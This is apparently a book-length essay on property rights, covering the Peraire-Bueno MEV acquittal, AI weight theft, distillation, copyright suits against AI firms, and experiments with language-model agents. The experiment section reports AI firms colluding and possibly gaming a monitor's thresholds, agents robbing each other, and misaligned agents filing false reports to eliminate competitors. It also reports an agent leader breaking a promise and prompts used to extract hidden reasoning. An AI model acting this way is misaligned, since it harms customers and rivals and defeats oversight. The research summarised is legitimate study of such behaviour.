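In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how. The brothers placed eight bait transactions, and the bots packaged their own trades around them. The brothers also controlled the validator due to propose the block, and it signed a header with two important fields set to zero. A relay called Ultrasound failed to check those fields and released the block's contents, which let the brothers replace some of the transactions with their own. In one example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

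American prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and conspiracy in May 2024, in the first federal case of its kind. A jury failed to agree on a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of all charges, and there will be no retrial.

Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to someone's decision. Clarke found that the zeros in the header could not meet this test, because the relay never checked them. She also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The defence had made a similar argument. DL News reported that a lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno said the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades in the block. He cited the acquittal of Avraham Eisenberg, who had exploited a flaw in a lending service that had no rules against it.

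Clarke ruled only on the laws that prosecutors had invoked, not on whether such conduct is legal in general. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the question was not whether the conduct was right or moral, or even whether it violated other laws. Other courts need not follow her ruling.

Even so, the case shows why fraud law is a poor remedy for sandwiching. An ordinary sandwich attacker makes two real trades and tells no lies. The people who lost money in this case were running sandwich bots themselves, and their victims would have found fraud even harder to prove. With DataAlways's corrections, the average loss per sandwiched trade is about $22, too little to justify suing an anonymous attacker who may live in another country.

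A court could do more if legislators banned sandwiching, or if a private service made traders promise not to do it before giving them access. Someone who broke that promise would be easier to sue than a stranger who read a public queue. The service would still have to find out who did it, which Heimbach and colleagues could not do even with three years of data.

Ethereum itself penalizes a validator that signs two conflicting blocks by taking part of its deposit. But in April 2023 a whole deposit of 32 ETH was worth about $60,000, so losing all of it would not have deterred anyone who expected to make $25 million.

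### Changing the network's rules

EIP-7732, a proposed change to Ethereum's rules, would move the auction between builders and validators into the network itself. Developers were running it on test networks in October 2026, ahead of an upgrade to the main network. Validators would receive bids directly and the network would enforce payment, so the auction would no longer need relays like the one that released the block in the Peraire-Bueno case. The change would protect builders and validators from each other, but it would do much less for users, because builders could still read their trades and choose their order.

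Wang and colleagues argue that EIP-7732 would also concentrate profits. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one participant earns nearly everything. In their simulations it rises from 0.17 when validators build their own blocks to 0.84 under EIP-7732, because builders who exploit MEV keep winning the auctions. But Ethereum has had specialist builders since 2022, and the proposal keeps the same kind of auction, so much of this increase has probably happened already. Validators also receive 95% of a block's value in the simulations, so the greater danger is that a few builders control the order of everyone's trades.

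An encrypted queue would do more for users. Nobody could read their trades until their sequence was fixed, and an attacker who cannot tell whether a transaction is buying or selling cannot safely trade ahead of it. Batch auctions instead make the order of trades within a batch irrelevant.

Encryption also has limits. A wallet or trading application sees the order before it is scrambled and could leak it, and regular trading habits remain easy to guess. Arbitrageurs would have to wait before correcting prices, and users might lose the payments that arbitrageurs now make to them. Designers are trying to shorten the wait. *The MEV Letter*, a weekly list of research from Flashbots, mentions a 2026 proposal by Murat Akdeniz that would let a design called LUCID unscramble trades within the same 12-second period and would require builders to put up a deposit they could lose.

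### Is MEV predation or a fee?

People who defend MEV point out that somebody has to decide the order of transactions. Selling the best positions is less wasteful than a bidding war in which the losers also pay, and part of the money goes to the validators who keep the network running. Users can set a minimum price and can usually choose a private channel. Blockworks' *Sandwich Attacks* describes the view that the bots follow the rules and are better than everyone else at finding loopholes, but adds that other users pay for their success and that the practice would probably be illegal in traditional finance. The comparison is not exact, because a stockbroker is barred from trading ahead of a client by his duty to that client, and a sandwich bot has no relationship with its victim.

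One test of whether a profit is predation is what would happen without the person taking it. Without the arbitrageur, the pool in the example would keep quoting 2,205 USDC for ETH that costs 2,000 elsewhere. Without the sandwich attacker, the user would get 47.62 ETH instead of 45.38, and an arbitrageur would still correct the price. The attacker therefore provides almost nothing that others would not, and his gain is predation. The user set a minimum price in case the market moved, but she did not agree to let someone move it against her. The money that reaches validators helps support the network, but an open fee could raise the same amount without singling out users whose trades were exposed.

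Arbitrage and liquidations are better described as production, although the reward may be larger than needed to get the work done. When ten bots can correct the same price, having all ten adds little over having one.

Olson's two kinds of bandit may help explain why some networks have so much less sandwiching. An Ethereum validator controls the order of trades for 12 seconds and may then wait months for another turn, so it has little reason to care whether a particular user comes back. The operators of Base and Arbitrum order every trade on their networks and earn fees from future ones, so they lose money if users leave. Attackers made almost nothing on either network. But the hidden queues and smaller trades there may explain this just as well, and Monad had no persistent attackers even though its validators take turns. Users also have to trust a single operator, because it can read every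 order and nothing in the design prevents it from trading ahead of them.

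## Who owns model weights, data and code that can be copied

The victim of a sandwich attack ends up with fewer tokens than she would otherwise have had, but someone who copies a program takes nothing away from its owner, who can still use it. Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Books, songs and software are non-rival, and so are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Land is rival, because two farmers cannot plant different crops in the same soil. The computers that run a model are also rival, so a copied model is worth little to someone without computers to run it.

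### Why land and ideas need different rules

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that people create property rights once the gains from having them exceed the cost of setting them up and enforcing them. His main example was the Montagnais, a hunting people of Quebec and Labrador. Before the fur trade, they hunted for their own food and clothing, and one hunter's kill hardly affected anyone else. Once Europeans began buying furs, hunters killed far more beavers, and nobody had a reason to spare an animal for breeding when someone else could catch it. By the early eighteenth century, families near Quebec had begun to mark off their own territories.

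Suppose a beaver's fur sells for 10, and leaving the animal to breed would yield furs worth 14 next year. A family that owns the territory gains 4 by waiting. If guarding the territory costs 6 per beaver, ownership isn't worthwhile. If the price of fur doubles, the gain rises to 8 and ownership becomes worthwhile.

Demsetz argued that without copyright and patents, most of the benefit of a new idea would go to the people who copied it, and its originator would have too little reason to develop it. This differs from the case for ownership as a way to prevent overhunting, because copying a program doesn't wear it out.

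Kenneth Arrow set out the resulting dilemma in a 1962 paper on the economics of invention. Once information exists, giving it to one more person costs almost nothing, so the best price for it is close to zero. But at that price nobody has a reason to produce it. An inventor who charges more shuts out people who could have used the invention at no cost to anyone. Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge its value until he has seen it, and by then he has no need to buy it. He concluded that markets would invest too little in invention and that governments or other non-profit bodies should pay for much of it.

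### An asset that costs 100 to make

Suppose an asset costs 100 to make, ten people each value it at 15, and copying it costs nothing. It is worth making because its users value it at 150 in total. But if anyone may copy it from the first day, its price falls to zero, and a maker who foresees this will not make it. A maker with an exclusive right can charge each user 15 and earn a profit of 50.

The maker can tolerate some copying. Seven buyers bring in 105, so if the other three people copy the asset, the maker still covers the cost and the copiers gain 45. If a fourth person copies it, revenue falls to 90, below the cost, and next time nobody makes the asset. The harm from copying is therefore the assets that never get made, which are as hard to count as the crops that farmers in Kenya didn't plant because they were afraid.

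Exclusion wastes nothing here, because everyone values the asset equally and everyone buys it. If five people instead valued it at 25 and five at 5, the total would still be 150, but the maker would earn most by charging 25. The five who value it at 5 would then go without it, even though giving them copies would cost nothing.

| Arrangement | Users | Maker's profit | Users' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
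| Anyone may copy at once, so nobody makes the asset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive right, price 15 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Seven people pay 15 and three copy | 10 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Exclusive right, unequal values, price 25 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Government pays the maker 100 and taxes each user 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Arrow's solution, in the last row, does as well as any other, but only because the government knows what the asset is worth. If people valued it at 8 each, the government would have spent 100 on something worth 80.

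The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) that makers can usually earn enough without patents or copyright. Copying takes time, and the maker is the only seller until copies appear. In the example, the maker needs no exclusive right if seven people buy before copies appear. British authors had no copyright in the United States for most of the nineteenth century, but American publishers paid them for early proofs to be first into print. Boldrin and Levine accept that makers should own the copies they have and be free to sell them, but they object to a further right to control what buyers do with the copies they buy.

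Their best-known case is James Watt's steam engine, which was under patent until 1800. They report that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades after it expired. George Selgin and John Turner reply that high-pressure engines came late because people thought them too dangerous, and that the patent may have hastened them by giving Richard Trevithick a reason to invent around it. Faster growth after the patent expired also doesn't show that anyone would have developed the engine without a patent. The head-start argument is stronger, but it depends on how long copying takes.

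### Keeping weights secret

Most leading AI developers keep their best weights on their own servers. Customers send questions and get answers without receiving a copy of the model. A dishonest employee or a competent hacker can still steal the weights, and a leak is permanent. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

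Trade-secret law punishes people who steal a secret or break a duty to keep it, if the owner took reasonable steps to protect it. It works best against insiders. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But competitors may discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product they obtained honestly. The law also protects only secrets, so once a leaked model has been widely downloaded, it may be of no use against people who download it later.

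Copyright could in principle be enforced against that person, but weights may not qualify for it. American law requires a human author, and an optimisation program sets the numbers that make up the weights. Engineers choose the model's design and training data, and a court might find enough creativity in those choices, although they determine the numbers only indirectly. A patent could cover a new training method, but the inventor would have to publish the method.

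Contracts can forbid things that no property right covers. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. It does little to stop a customer who signs up under a false name, or someone who gets the outputs from a third party.

### Distillation

Others can copy a good deal of what a model can do even if its weights stay on its owner's servers. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the teacher's weights. This resembles Arrow's problem of selling information, because a company cannot sell answers without showing them to people who might learn from them.

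AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. Distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model still needs computing power.

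An imperfect copy can harm the maker as much as an exact one. Suppose that a rival spends 30 on a student of the asset in the example, and that users value the student at 12 instead of 15. The rival covers its cost by charging ten users 3 each. The maker can then charge at most 6, because users would otherwise prefer the student, and the 60 it would collect from ten users is less than the 100 it spent. The maker recovers its spending only if it has already sold enough at the higher price. American companies kept releasing stronger models through 2025 and 2026, so distillation has evidently not destroyed the reward for making them, though it may have reduced it.

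On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described fake accounts, resellers that removed identifying details, and prompts that asked a model to narrate reasoning its owner had meant to hide. They also said that the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost left out data acquired through malicious distillation. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

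Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that Just Security repeats. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so it is hard to spot a distiller by looking at one account at a time.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers use everywhere. The ministry said that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models, objected to American terms of use that exclude whole regions, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The reply does not address permission. The American companies had forbidden distillation, whereas a company that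 publishes its weights under a licence allowing others to train on them has agreed to it.

China's Ministry of Commerce had also argued in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. Moonshot, for instance, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, the model Moonshot allegedly copied, on 9 June. Five weeks is too short to build a large model from scratch. But according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the advisory alleges that Moonshot used distilled data in the last stages of training, which can be much quicker.

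Nobody has established how much distillation has contributed to China's progress in AI. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents that Reuters reviewed show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributes. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without answers from American models and comparing the results.

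American companies have mostly lobbied the US government instead of suing. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government had not put any of the Chinese model companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Zhou also reports that Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from editing conversation history, which had helped distillers extract a model's reasoning.

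The agencies' advisory also suggests that companies should secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay for worse answers and have no way of finding out.

### Books, photographs and song lyrics

AI developers also copy other people's work to train their models. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American copyright suits against AI companies on 29 August 2026, up from 97 in late March. The main issue in these cases is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier made something new and whether the result competes with the original.

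| Case | Ruling | What the developer copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, California | June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta, California | June 2025 | Books | Meta won because the authors had too little evidence of harm |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London | November 2025 | Photographs | The weights were not an infringing copy |
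| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | November 2025 | Song lyrics | The weights contained copies of the lyrics |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Philadelphia | September 2026 | Summaries of legal points | Copying them to build a direct competitor was not fair use |

Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The books would have cost perhaps $10 million at $20 each, and the judge had found no fault with training on books that Anthropic bought and scanned. The case therefore discourages developers from using pirate libraries, but an author is still paid for only one ordinary sale by a company whose model may compete with her.

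Two days after the first ruling, another judge of the same court took that competition more seriously. In the Meta case, he thought that training would often be illegal because a model could flood the market with rival books. Meta still won, and in a July summary the law professor Contreras (2026) attributes this to poor work by the authors' lawyers.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT could produce much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court inferred that the model had memorised them and held that this counted as copying. It also held that the copying was not covered by Europe's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers analyse works unless the owner opts out.

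The High Court in London had ruled a week earlier that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store any of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training happened in Britain. The judge found only limited infringement of Getty's trade marks, in images that carried its watermark. Both courts may be right, since they applied different laws to different facts. A model can reproduce a famous lyric word for word and still retain nothing recognisable of most of the pictures it was trained on.

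The Ross ruling is the first by an American appeals court on AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database in which editors summarise the legal points in court opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search engine on the summaries. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* recounts that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence and that Ross got the material through another company, LegalEase. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the summaries had "a creative spark" and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly.

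Mills reads the ruling as a bar to fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That seems too broad, because the judge called it an ordinary copyright case, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court carefully distinguished it from cases about generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the rule against owning an idea that people can express in only a few ways. That rule could matter here because there may be few short ways to summarise a point of law.

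Some owners sell licences instead of suing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. Small owners are less likely to get a deal. If a blog post is worth $3 to a developer and negotiating a licence costs $50, there will be no deal, even if the blogger would gladly accept $1. President Trump made a similar argument in 2025, when he said that AI companies could not pay for every article. A society like GEMA lowers the cost by licensing many songs at once. But refusing to bargain can also be a business strategy. One early investor in Suno, a music generator, said he would probably not have invested if the company had started with record label deals.

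### Developers on both sides

CyberScoop points out that the American companies that complain about distillation are also defendants in many of these copyright suits. Anthropic has paid authors for copying their books and has accused Chinese companies of copying its models. Disney is suing MiniMax, one of the six companies in the advisory.

A developer could defend both positions by arguing that its model learns from books to do something new, whereas a distilled model is a substitute for the original. The Ross ruling supports that distinction, and so does the difference between reading public material and opening accounts under false names. But authors also say that AI-generated books are substitutes for theirs, and downloading books from a pirate library is no more honest than opening a fake account. A rule based on how the copier got the material and whether the result replaces the original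 would prohibit some conduct on each side.

Like a distiller, Ross trained a competing product on a rival's output. But AI companies would find the ruling hard to use against distillers, because human editors wrote the Westlaw summaries, while an AI model's answers may have no human author and therefore no copyright.

### Code and weights that people give away

Open-source programmers let anyone use, copy and change their code. Many of them rely on copyright to keep it open. The GNU General Public License, for example, requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to pass on the source code under the same terms. This stops a company from selling a closed version of the program, but the company can still run a modified version on its own servers without sharing its source code, because that is not distribution. Simpler licences require little more than credit.

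A group of programmers sued GitHub because they say its AI coding assistant, Copilot, reproduces their code without the credit that their licences require. Their appeal was still pending in August 2026.

People produce a great deal of software that others can copy freely. In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, but that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion if each had to write for itself what it uses. The second figure assumes, implausibly, that companies would not share or buy replacements, but the gap shows how much duplication free copying can avoid.

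The makers earn their money from other products and services. A company could give away the asset that costs 100 in the example and still make a profit if each of the ten users paid 12 more for its computers or support. Someone who values the asset at more than 100 would make it for his own use and lose nothing by sharing it. If all ten value it at 15, at least seven must share the cost, and each would prefer to leave it to the others, as Olson would expect.

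Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, but often not the training data. Chinese companies lead this part of the market. According to Egypt Independent, this is partly because Chinese customers are unwilling to pay for software, and partly because people abroad could keep using products built on a published model even if the United States sanctioned the model's developer. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a US congressional commission, adds that Chinese developers have had sustained state support, which is partly Arrow's solution. American companies also benefit. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers sell products based on Chinese open models.

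The Trump administration has tried to protect American models without discouraging this sharing. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open weights and what it called legitimate distillation in the same week it accused Moonshot of copying Fable. The two policies may conflict. If the American official is right that distillation is the main reason Chinese models caught up, the free models depend on closed models that their makers could charge for, and the free ones would improve more slowly if distillation stopped. If the people close to the Chinese developers are right, open models could carry on largely without it.

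### Who gets paid when an agent copies itself

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and can buy and sell things as it does so. Copying an agent raises questions that copying a song does not, because the copy can take on work, owe money and receive payment. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulates the same act of copying under three ownership rules.

Their simulation has sixteen agents that plan routes, an exact copy of each agent's planning skill, and eight customers. The customers post 64 tasks and set aside the payment for each in advance. Only four tasks can run at a time, because computing power is scarce.

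| Rule | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy is a new supplier | The copy | Whichever supplier takes the task | That supplier | 40 |
| The copy is licensed capacity | The original owner | A temporary worker that exists for one task | The original owner | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| The copy is a successor | The copy | The original and its successor jointly | Whichever of them does the task | 40 |

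Under the third rule, the successor also inherits the original's standing commitment to do work, but not the money in the original's account. The agents completed all 64 tasks by the same routes and in the same times under every rule, so watching only the computers would not have revealed which rule was in force.

Gurney and Morstatter wanted to show that each rule is coherent enough to run, and they don't claim that any is efficient. No task failed and every account started empty, so the joint duty and the rule about inheriting money never affected anyone. A failed task would have revealed how the rules differ. A temporary worker with no account could not refund a customer, so someone would have to decide whether its owner must pay. The answer depends on how the law identifies an agent and holds it liable.

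The rule could also affect how much suppliers copy themselves. Suppose sixteen suppliers share the 64 tasks by lot and get four each on average. One of them makes sixteen copies of itself, which pass their earnings back to it. If each copy counts as a new supplier, this family holds 17 of the 32 places and can expect 34 tasks. If all the others do the same, each family can again expect four tasks, and the four computers do no more work than before. If copies count only as licensed capacity and add no places in the lottery, nobody gains by making them.

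## Experiments that put AI agents under different rules

In historical cases, many things changed at once, and nobody can rerun Russia's privatisation with honest judges. But researchers can restart a small society of AI agents as often as they like and change one rule at a time. The agents are language models. In each round, a program sends each model a description of its situation, called a prompt, the model replies with an action, and the program works out the results.

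*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, gave nine agents based on GPT-3.5 some land and food and let them farm, trade or rob each other. A victim could resist, or accept the robber as a permanent superior in return for protection. In all four of the basic runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39.1% of actions before all agents were under one ruler to 3.7% afterwards, and farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%.

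The result resembles the rise of Olson's stationary bandit, but Dai and colleagues built much of it into the rules. An agent that submitted could never become independent again, so the number of independent agents could only fall. When an agent submitted, its subordinates passed automatically to its new superior.

### A written ban and a schedule of fines

More recent experiments compare several sets of rules in the same world. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which two AI firms decided each round how much to make of two products. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but each could see the last 30 rounds and keep notes. Earlier research had found that AI firms in such a market often divide it, each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival, so customers pay more.

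The firms in the first group of runs had no rule against collusion. In the second group, their prompts included a written ban. In the third, a monitoring program checked for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published schedule. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could end with exclusion from the market for several rounds. Firms that went back to competing earned credits that reduced their fines. Each group had 90 runs, with six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

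| Degree of collusion | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average collusion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, from 3.20 to 2.40 for a pair of Grok firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms. Each average comes from only 15 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Penalties lowered the score in all six combinations.

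Like the feuding German lords, a firm that cares only about profit will obey a rule only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain from breaking it. A ban without a penalty can influence only a firm that is willing to obey it anyway. The threat of punishment was not enough to make the firms comply, since the monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions.

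The experiment may overstate how much customers would gain. The monitor looked for concentrated sales and specialised firms, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. A firm that learned to stay just below the monitor's thresholds would get a good score even if prices remained high. It could make about 77% of a product's sales and still pass the concentration test for firms seeking relief from fines. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that.

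The firms in the third group also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, while the text of the ban never changed. Runs with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from punishment.

### Agents that must pay to punish

The firms in that market did not have to pay for their enforcer. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents would choose to live under sanctions and pay for them. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a game in which each agent received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members of the group.

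When all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back only about 23% of each token it puts in. Each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, although all would gain if everyone contributed everything. Before each round, the agents chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could reward or fine each other. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, while a token spent on a fine took three from the target.

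| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
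| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of them cooperated less, and o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. In an earlier experiment with people, the average contribution was 18.3 tokens, and about 93% of players had chosen the group with sanctions by the end. People used fines more than rewards, but every model used rewards more. Rewards only move tokens between players, so the group loses none, whereas each token spent on a fine destroys four in total.

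These figures don't show that sanctions caused the cooperation, because the agents chose their own group and the more cooperative models may have been more likely to choose the one with sanctions. The medium-effort version of o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed about the same amount whatever happened. Most models played the game five times, but o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini played it only once.

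In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a single manager the power to reward and punish in a similar game with five agents. They report that Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But only the agents in groups with a manager could talk to each other. In a separate test, Grok agents that could talk but had no manager contributed 95% of the time. Qwen Plus contributed nothing when it was grouped only with copies of itself and could not talk. It contributed 62% of the time when it could talk, and between 56% and 76% of the time when it also had a manager. Conversation may therefore explain most of the effect that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to management.

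Their groups of mixed models provide a better test because these agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, and by half a point in the only mixture without it. That mixture included Grok, which, like Qwen, contributes little when grouped only with copies of itself. In another group without a manager, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the other members can restrain one free rider but not two, although cooperation also fell in the mixture that had Qwen but not Grok. These results count any contribution above zero as cooperation, which is a generous measure.

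### False reports against competitors

A manager in that game can see what everyone contributes. In a large network of agents that belong to different companies, nobody may be able to watch them all, so the network may have to rely on agents to report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings: agents advertising products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing fleets sharing a lake.

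Half of the agents in each simulation were misaligned, meaning here inclined to break the rules to get ahead. The researchers instructed some to win at all costs. They produced others by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to the three settings.

At first, a single report was enough to remove the accused agent. Misaligned agents used reports to remove competitors that had broken no rules, much as Russian raiders used the courts. In the advertising and chatbot settings, agents that followed the rules disappeared almost as fast as the misaligned ones. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code misused reports without being told to, and some wrote about eliminating competitors in their reasoning.

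In the fishing setting, these trained agents mostly reported real violations. A fleet that took too many fish harmed everyone else on the lake, so an agent gained by reporting offenders. By contrast, an advertiser gained from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. However, agents told to win at all costs made false reports in the fishing setting too, and most of the fleets were gone within three rounds.

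Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. This helped, but an agent whose report failed could file another. They also tried removing agents whose reports failed, which deterred abuse but punished honest mistakes just as severely.

Their next system gave each agent a reliability score of (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*), where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check and *f* the number that failed. A new agent starts at two thirds. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused, and the check happens only when the total reaches two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a bad record needs others to make the same accusation.

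An agent can exploit this score by mixing true reports with false ones, so Ye and Steinhardt gave false reports more weight and increased the penalty with each one. They replaced *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so with *k* = 3 the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. The table shows the scores of an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports.

| Reports filed | Simple score | Each false report counts as three | Penalty also grows each time |
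|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 true, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With the simple score, this agent never falls below 0.5, however many false reports it files, but growing penalties keep lowering its score. At 0.13, it would take six reports from agents like it to trigger one check.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each system on how well it separated violators from innocent agents, with 1 meaning no better than removing agents at random. Against the trained agents in the advertising setting, immediate removal scored 1.33, checking every report scored 1.89, and growing penalties scored 2.76. Growing penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. When both systems removed the same share of violators, growing penalties removed about half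 as many innocent agents as immediate removal did.

No system was best in every test. Removing agents whose reports failed scored 6.83 against chatbots explicitly instructed to abuse the system, much better than the 1.83 for growing penalties. But it scored 0.72 against the trained chatbots, worse than random. Growing penalties are therefore safer when an operator doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. They still remove some innocent agents, and a false accuser loses only its influence unless other agents report it. The simulations also leave out attempts to deceive the model that checks the reports.

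### Leaders and officials

Competition also develops over positions of power. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, used GPT and DeepSeek models to run 24 worlds of six agents each for 25 days. An agent used energy every day and stopped permanently when it ran out. Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day. In six of the worlds, an elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In another six, the agents held the same elections, but a computer assigned the puzzles at random.

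Giving the leader real power raised inequality by 0.085 on an index from 0 to 1 that combines access to work with energy holdings. Sorting the same 12 worlds into two groups at random would produce a difference this large about one time in 40. Leaders gave themselves more work, but they also did some good, as Olson would expect of self-interested leaders. There were about 2.7 fewer days when nobody received any work, and the longest any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

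Some candidates offered work in return for votes. One promised a supporter a place but, after winning, gave all three places to others. The candidate later admitted breaking the promise.

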